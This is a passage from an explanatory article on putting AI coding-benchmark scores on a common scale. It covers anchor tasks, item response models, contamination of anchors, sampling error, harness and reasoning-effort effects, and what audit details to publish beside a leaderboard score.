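| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

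Scores fall by 20 points on average, but subtracting 20 from each old score would put Opus 5.5 at 34.6%, 11 points too low, and Kimi K3 at 24.2%, more than six points too high. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, since Kimi's fall is still more than three times that of Opus.

A fitted line does better, though not for every model. Suppose SWE-2 had no longer been available when version 2.0 came out. A line fitted to the other seven models, with a slope of about 2.6, predicts that SWE-2 would score about 34% and stay in third place, but it scored 23.9% and came sixth. Predicting each of the other models the same way gives an error of less than four points. A tester with no 2.0 result for SWE-2 would have had no warning that it was the exception.

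It isn't clear from the published scores why SWE-2 fell so far. The new tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, which may expose weaknesses that smaller tasks did not. SWE-2 may have had more exposure to the old tasks or to similar ones. Chance could also have contributed, because SWE-2 and the next three models in the old ranking were within three points of each other, and the main score is based on 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

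Contaminated anchor models can also bias a link. Suppose two sets are equally hard, but one of three anchor models had seen some of the old tasks and gained ten points from it. Its score falls by ten on the new set, the anchors' average score falls by 3.3, and the tester wrongly concludes that the new set is 3.3 points harder. This makes the withdrawn model's estimated score on the new set too low and every new model's lead over it too large.

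### Linking through anchor tasks

A benchmark's owner can plan ahead by putting some of the same tasks in every round. The old model's January results on those tasks remain useful after its developer withdraws it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that educational tests link versions of an exam in both ways, through questions that appear in several versions or through people who take more than one.

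Anchor tasks must stay secret for as long as the link depends on them, which is harder than keeping a single test secret because they go to more companies in every round. They also need a suitable range of difficulty, because a task that every model solves, or that none does, can't separate the models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only items that at least one reference model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and generates new items for models outside the range that the anchors cover.

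A handful of anchor tasks isn't enough. Suppose the old model solves 15 of 30 anchor tasks and the new one solves 18, with six that only the new model solves and three that only the old one does. The new model leads by ten percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is also about ten points.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues used 100 anchor questions from each dataset to predict models' scores on the full datasets, with an average error of 2 to 3 percentage points. They chose anchors that represented the full variety of questions, which worked much better than choosing those that best separated strong models from weak ones. They needed results from dozens of reference models, and about 100 in one of the two trials. Their datasets consist of short questions on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and some have more than 10,000 items. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so 100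 anchors would be nearly the whole benchmark.

### Item response models

An item response model uses every available result, including those of models that attempted different tasks. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the probability that the model solves the task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of passing is 50%. The probability is 73% if ability is higher by 1 and 27% if it is lower by 1. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of passes and failures. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the tester has to fix one value, for example by setting the average difficulty of the anchors to 0.

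Failing a hard task lowers a model's estimated ability less than failing an easy one. This lets the tester compare a model that solved 40% of a hard set with one that solved 60% of an easy set, provided that enough models or tasks connect the two sets. If none do, the formula can't determine how much the sets differ in difficulty.

The calculation also assumes that an anchor is equally hard in every round, and a leak breaks this assumption. Suppose all the anchors have difficulty 0 and the old model has ability 0, so it solves half of them. The new model's true ability is 0.40, enough to solve 60%. But a quarter of the anchors have leaked into its training data, and it solves all of those. It therefore solves 70% of the anchors overall, and its estimated ability is more than double its true ability.

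June's other tasks have a true difficulty of 0.40, so the new model solves half of them. If the new model is the only link between the two sets, the estimated difficulty of those tasks will be wrong too. A third model, which is no better than the old one and has seen none of the anchors, then attempts only June's other tasks.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| New model's ability | 0.40 | 0.84 |
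| Difficulty of June's other tasks | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Third model's ability | 0 | 0.44 |

The third model solves 40% of the June tasks, but its estimated ability is now slightly higher than the new model's true ability. One model's exposure to the anchors has inflated the score of another that never saw them. Using several linking models reduces the error if only one is contaminated, but later models are all more likely to have seen old anchors, so their errors tend to be in the same direction.

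A tester can look for anchors that have become much easier for new models while others of similar difficulty have not, and leave those that became easier out of the link. This check works only when a few anchors leak, because a leak of all of them looks like real progress.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI uses a similar method to combine whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model the score of model m on benchmark b as

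score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. When capability exceeds difficulty by 1, for example, the model scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and 62% on one with a slope of 0.5.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4o is at 1.77, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The estimates probably overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had yet done well on them.

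Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 set to 150, and Epoch AI recalculates everything when new results arrive. An old model's value can therefore change slightly even if nobody has tested it again, so anyone who quotes the index should give the date. Habba and colleagues avoid this by never recalculating the anchors' values, but any early error then stays in the scale.

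The index gives each model a single score for general capability, and a model may be better or worse at coding than that score suggests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch AI also publishes an index for software engineering, which is better suited to choosing a code model.

The formula also doesn't separate skill from exposure, so inflated scores produce an inflated capability estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates models whose developers optimise for its benchmarks, and cites some evidence that developers of open models do this more. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a leak in one of them, but it doesn't help if a developer has tuned a model towards most of them.

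An assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. CAISI (2026) fitted the simple model to 35 models' results on individual tasks from 16 benchmarks, including private tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's scale, it was closest to GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results.

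| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench (private) | Ability on CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 1,260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 749 ± 46 |

PortBench tests how well models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. On this scale, 200 points triple the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 scores five points lower than Opus on SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test, and 16 points lower on the private one. Exposure to the public test could have produced this pattern, but GPT-5.4 mini shows nearly the same one, and all four models score within eight points of each other on the public test, which may be too easy to separate them.

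### Combining coding leaderboards

Ge and colleagues built an item response model specifically for coding agents, using SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark of making programs faster. The same combination of model and harness seldom appears on two leaderboards, so there are few anchors. Individual models and harnesses appear on several leaderboards more often. Ge and colleagues therefore split ability into two parts, one for the model and one for the harness, and add them:

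P = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − δ).

They tested this on combinations of model and harness that were missing from the software's training data, although each model and each harness appeared there separately. They measured how often the software gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the result was 93%, compared with 85% when predicting from each task's average success rate alone. The software's advance estimate of a new combination's ability was about as accurate as an estimate from running the combination on ten random tasks, so it is a useful starting point but a poor replacement for testing.

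Predictions were much weaker for a benchmark that no agent had attempted. On SWE-Bench Pro, with difficulty estimated from the tasks' text, code and tests, the figure was 70%. Guessing gives 50%, and a model fitted to the actual results reaches 91%. A tester therefore can't put two sets of tasks on one scale just by having a language model read the tasks and judge their difficulty.

Giving each task its own slope, as Ho and colleagues do for whole benchmarks, creates another difficulty. Two code models that solve the same number of tasks can then get different ability estimates if they fail on different ones, as *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out. When all tasks share one slope, code models that attempt the same tasks always rank by the number they solve, which readers can check by counting. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust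 Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn about conclusions from small sets of models and from sets whose abilities don't follow a normal distribution, and many coding leaderboards have both problems.

Ability scores have no obvious meaning on their own. *BRIDGE* (2026) found that estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task, so a tester can convert an ability score into a task length. This conversion makes the scores easier to interpret but does not remove any bias in them.

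### Sampling error

Suppose models A and B attempt the same 110 tasks. A different choice of tasks would have given a different result, even with a perfect link or a rerun.

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 50 | 10 |
| A fails | 20 | 30 |

A scores 54.5% and B 63.6%, a gap of 9.1 points. The 80 tasks on which they agree don't affect the gap. If b is the number of tasks that only B solves, c the number that only A solves and n the total, the standard error of the gap is

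√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(30 − 0.9) / 110, or about 4.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 18.7 points, so the data don't quite rule out a tie. If each model had an even chance of winning each of the 30 disputed tasks, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten.

Running both models on the same tasks made this comparison more precise. If they had scored 54.5% and 63.6% on two separate sets of 110 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 6.6 points. Equating the two sets would add more error. If that step had a standard error of four points, the total standard error would be √(6.6² + 4²), or about 7.7 points.

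Detecting the two-point lead in the example at the start of this section would take far more tasks. If the models again disagreed on 27% of tasks, bringing the standard error down to one point would take about 2,700. Most repository benchmarks have a few hundred tasks at most, so two models that close are effectively tied.

### Variants of one seed are not independent tasks

A tester could reach 110 tasks with less work by making five variants of each of 22 seed problems. But a model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new problem would. If all five variants always gave the same result, the 110 tasks would provide no more information than the 22 seed problems.

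If each seed has m variants, and the difference between the models' results has a correlation of r between variants of the same seed, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r).

With five variants and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is about 2.05, so the standard error in the example rises from 4.9 to about 10 points. The 110 variants give about as much information as 26 independent tasks. The simplest remedy is to average each model's results over the variants of each seed and treat the 22 averages as the data. Tasks from the same repository have the same problem, though usually to a lesser degree.

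### Harness, reasoning effort and attempts

A common scale is little use if the models ran under different conditions. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured how much the harness matters by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a harness that, before each step, generates several possible actions and has the model rate them.

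METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe probably did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raising Opus's token limit from eight million to 32 million in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

These results suggest that a developer's own harness isn't always an advantage, but they cover only two models on METR's tasks. The harness made a much larger difference to GPT-4, as described earlier, but that comparison involved a weaker model and a much cruder early harness. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 also did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If that holds up, no common harness is neutral between the two models, and Ge and colleagues' method of adding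 a fixed amount for each harness will misjudge both.

Smaller details, such as the prompt, can matter as much. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer. CAISI also notes that the scores it measures on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit.

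Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. *What FrontierCode actually tells*, a commentary on the benchmark, warns that the same label means different things for different models. Two models set to "high" may therefore use very different amounts of computation. The commentary also notes that Claude Opus 4.8 did not always do better at its maximum setting than at the one below.

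Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes another approach, which is to run each model five times at every effort level and report the level with the best average. This scores each model at its best setting but favours models with more settings. Suppose a model is equally good at every level and each level's average has a random error of two points. The reported score will then be too high by an average of 1.1 points if the model has two levels, and 2.3 points if it has five. The tester could avoid this by choosing the level on a separate set of tasks. FrontierCode's models also ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so each score reflects a combination of model, harness and setting.

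A buyer may learn more from results across the whole range of effort levels. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard for Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, lists most models once for each effort level, with the average cost, tokens and number of steps per task. The buyer can then compare an older model at high effort with a newer one at the same cost.

The scores being compared also have to combine repeated attempts by the same rule. A model that solves every task 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 60%. With many attempts at each task, it scores close to 100% if a task counts as solved after one success. It also scores close to 100% if at least half the attempts must succeed, which is the rule Ge and colleagues used for Terminal-Bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a clearer way to report repeated attempts. The benchmark has 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each, and its leaderboard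 gives the average of five runs as the main score, alongside the best and worst runs.

### What to publish beside a score

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's owner did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a second score if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest. Companies' internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard.

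A comparison over time also needs the test conditions and the method of linking. For models A and B, the published record might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | B solved 70 of 110 tasks and A 60; B alone solved 20 and A alone 10 |
| Uncertainty | 9.1 points, standard error 4.9; no two tasks share a seed |
| Dates | Tasks from June to August; both models' training ended in May or earlier |
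| Link | None needed, since both models ran the same tasks |
| Conditions | Same harness and version, token limit and number of runs; effort level and cost for each model |
| Audit | Two engineers read every task, repaired 14 and removed 9 |
| Unstated requirements | Three tests need a name that the instructions omit |
| Leakage | No internet access or later project history; recall tests flagged 20 tasks |
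| Cleaner subset | Without the flagged tasks, B solved 54 of 90 and A 49 |

In the last line, B's lead shrinks from 9.1 points to 5.6 because half of its ten-task advantage comes from the 20 flagged tasks. Readers can't tell this from the headline scores alone.

One objection is that auditing takes too long. Dan and colleagues' engineers needed two hours per task, so auditing 110 tasks would take 220 hours. A large laboratory can easily spare that time, but a volunteer who maintains a public leaderboard may not be able to. However, the benchmark's owner has to audit each task only once, and everyone who uses it benefits. Most of the other entries take almost no work, because the tester already has the information. An owner who can't do a full audit could review a random sample.

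A more serious objection is that the audit trail could leak the answers. A list of unstated requirements contains the details that let a model pass an unfair test from memory. Transcripts of successful attempts contain whole solutions, and a list of flagged tasks shows developers which ones to study. If this material enters the next model's training data, that model will have an advantage on the same benchmark.

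Much of the record, including counts, dates, costs and error margins, gives no answers away. For the rest, an owner could publish totals at once and release the verdicts on individual tasks when it retires those tasks. To show that nobody had altered the verdicts in the meantime, it could start by publishing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Anchor tasks still in use would need a confidential audit, like other private tasks. Unstated requirements can go into the instructions, which every model receives.
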